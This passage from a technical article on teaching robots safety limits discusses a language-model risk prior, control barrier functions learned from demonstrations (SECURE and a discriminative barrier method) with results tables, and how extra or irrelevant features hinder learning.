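This formula also determines what happens when the language model's common-sense prior conflicts with a user's preferences. Suppose someone is happy to carry coffee 10 cm from an old laptop, but the language model gives the pair a prior of 0. Viability can't reach 0.1 at any distance under 21 cm, however many videos the person records. If the prior is 1 but the person keeps a bowl well away from everything, the likelihood can make the robot keep its distance too, provided the videos include the bowl or something like it. Users can therefore make the robot much more careful than the language model suggests, but only slightly less careful.

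That arrangement is better for safety, but it differs from ordinary Bayesian updating, in which enough evidence can overturn any prior other than 0 or 1. An operator can add rules to the language model's prompt, which is probably the right way to handle the old laptop. Someone would also have to add people to the object list, since none of its 338 categories is a person.

The method agreed with human judgment in two small tests. In the first, it picked the least and most risky of five videos in each of two scenes, and all four choices matched those of 17 people. General-purpose models from OpenAI and Google matched the people's choices less reliably, but they were given only two frames of each video, compared with 20 for the risk model.

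In the second test, 14 people rated the riskiness of motions in 16 robot tasks, giving 224 ratings for each method. A planner that used the risk field received the best rating 134 times, compared with 62 for a person steering the robot and 13 and 14 for two policies trained on about 30 demonstrations. Counting the best and second-best ratings together, the planner and the person were almost equal, at 196 and 191. The raters judged only risk, so the study doesn't show whether the planner kept more distance than people wanted.

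### Learning the limit itself

When the person wants a hard limit, the robot can learn that limit directly as a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is positive where the robot is safe and negative where it isn't. The robot may take an action only if

[h(next state) − h(current state)] / Δt + α(h(current state)) ≥ 0,

where Δt is the length of a time step and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Suppose h is the arm's distance from the laptop minus 20 cm, and α(h) is 2h per second. The arm may then approach at up to 40 cm per second when it is 40 cm away, at 10 cm per second when it is 25 cm away, and not at all at 20 cm. The condition makes the arm slow down before it reaches the limit.

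Someone still has to supply unsafe examples for training h. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "near-dangerous" states instead of accidents. While the robot stands still holding a cup, the person moves their arm to a distance from the cup that they consider unsafe, and tilts the cup further than they would like. A network learns to give these states negative values and the demonstrated states positive ones. The method, SECURE, then samples several actions from the robot's ordinary policy, discards those that break the condition, and averages the rest.

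The table compares SECURE with adversarial IRL, which learns a reward and a policy together but has no barrier.

| Task | Dangerous runs, adversarial IRL | Dangerous runs, SECURE | Successful runs, adversarial IRL | Successful runs, SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving among 16 cars | 75.4% | 4.2% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Pushing a tall block in simulation | 31.3% | 0% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Cutting food beside a person's arm | 100% | 0% | 80% | 90% |

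The last row comes from only ten runs with a physical robot. A method with a true danger rate of 26% would have a 5% chance of ten safe runs, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show that the robot is safe with a knife.

Twelve people also taught SECURE their own limits and then reached for books while the robot placed a cup of coffee nearby. Safety ratings were highest, at 35.4 out of 42, when the robot learned the task from everyone's demonstrations and the barrier from the participant's own, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. With a barrier learned from everyone's data, one participant felt that the robot was aiming the cup at their face, and another found the robot overly safe. Averaging over people with different comfort distances could explain both complaints.

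Teaching a robot a personal barrier takes effort. Each participant supplied about 2,500 safe and 2,500 near-dangerous states in a session of less than an hour. In the block-pushing task, performance fell when Yang and colleagues used only a tenth of the data. SECURE also treats every demonstrated state as safe, and it needs a model of how each action changes the state.

*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no near-dangerous examples. The learner treats the expert's states as safe and its own as unsafe, and trains a barrier function h to separate them. The change in h also supplies the reward, so the learner improves by behaving more like the expert. The demonstrations need to include only states, not actions. A penalty on steep changes in h extends the safe region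 a short distance around each demonstrated state.

A small robot car was trained in simulation and then drove five times through each of four new obstacle layouts on a physical course. One version chose its actions with a policy network and the other with a planner.

| Version | Collisions without barrier | Collisions with barrier | Reached goal without barrier | Reached goal with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
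| Policy network | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Planner | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

By the same reasoning as for the cutting task, 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The planner is the more useful result, because avoiding collisions is not enough if the car reaches its goal only once in 20 attempts. In simulation, the barrier cut the planner's collision rate from 12.3% to zero but lowered its average reward from 0.46 to 0.34.

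Treating the learner's own behaviour as unsafe introduces a new error. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that the barrier can suppress safe behaviour that the expert happened not to show. If everyone in the recordings carries the cup along the front edge of the table, the robot may learn that the back edge is forbidden. Near-dangerous examples make this less likely because the person shows where the danger is. A person can't tell from either kind of barrier why a state is unsafe, so they have no feature weight to adjust if they find the robot too cautious.

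### What an extra feature costs

Adding a feature can cause problems even though the robot can learn a weight of zero for it, because demonstrations often can't show which of several features should get the weight. Suppose closeness to the laptop, cup height and closeness to a charger beside the laptop each have a value of 0.8 on route A, 0.2 on route B and 0 on route C. The robot considers three hypotheses, one for each feature, in which the person weighs that feature equally with length. All three give route B a probability of 0.59, so if they start out equally probable, each stays at one third however often the person takes B. With ten such features, the laptop hypothesis would stay at 10%.

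The robot is at least uncertain, so it has a reason to ask. If it can't ask, it has to avoid all ten things, which may leave no reasonable route, or pick one to avoid and risk being wrong.

Extra inputs cause the same problem in a network. Bobu and colleagues could describe their arm and the objects with up to 97 numbers, many of them redundant. The network often based the new feature on coincidental correlations among these numbers. Even with fewer numbers, they had difficulty training on positions and orientations together, so they reported results for one or the other. Hwang and colleagues describe similar overfitting in networks that learn a whole reward.

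An irrelevant feature can also worsen a robot's behavior. In grid-world tests of FLEX, a comparison method that could only add features earned the maximum reward of 1.00 when the robot was only missing a feature, but 0.59 when the robot also had an irrelevant one.

Removing features, as FLEX and the language-model filter in Merker and colleagues' method both do, brings back the original danger. For safety limits, it seems better to give a doubtful feature a low prior probability than to delete it, because later evidence can then raise that probability. The most useful evidence comes from separating the objects. If someone moves the charger to a far corner and the person takes route B three more times, the odds become about 14 to 1 for the laptop over the charger.
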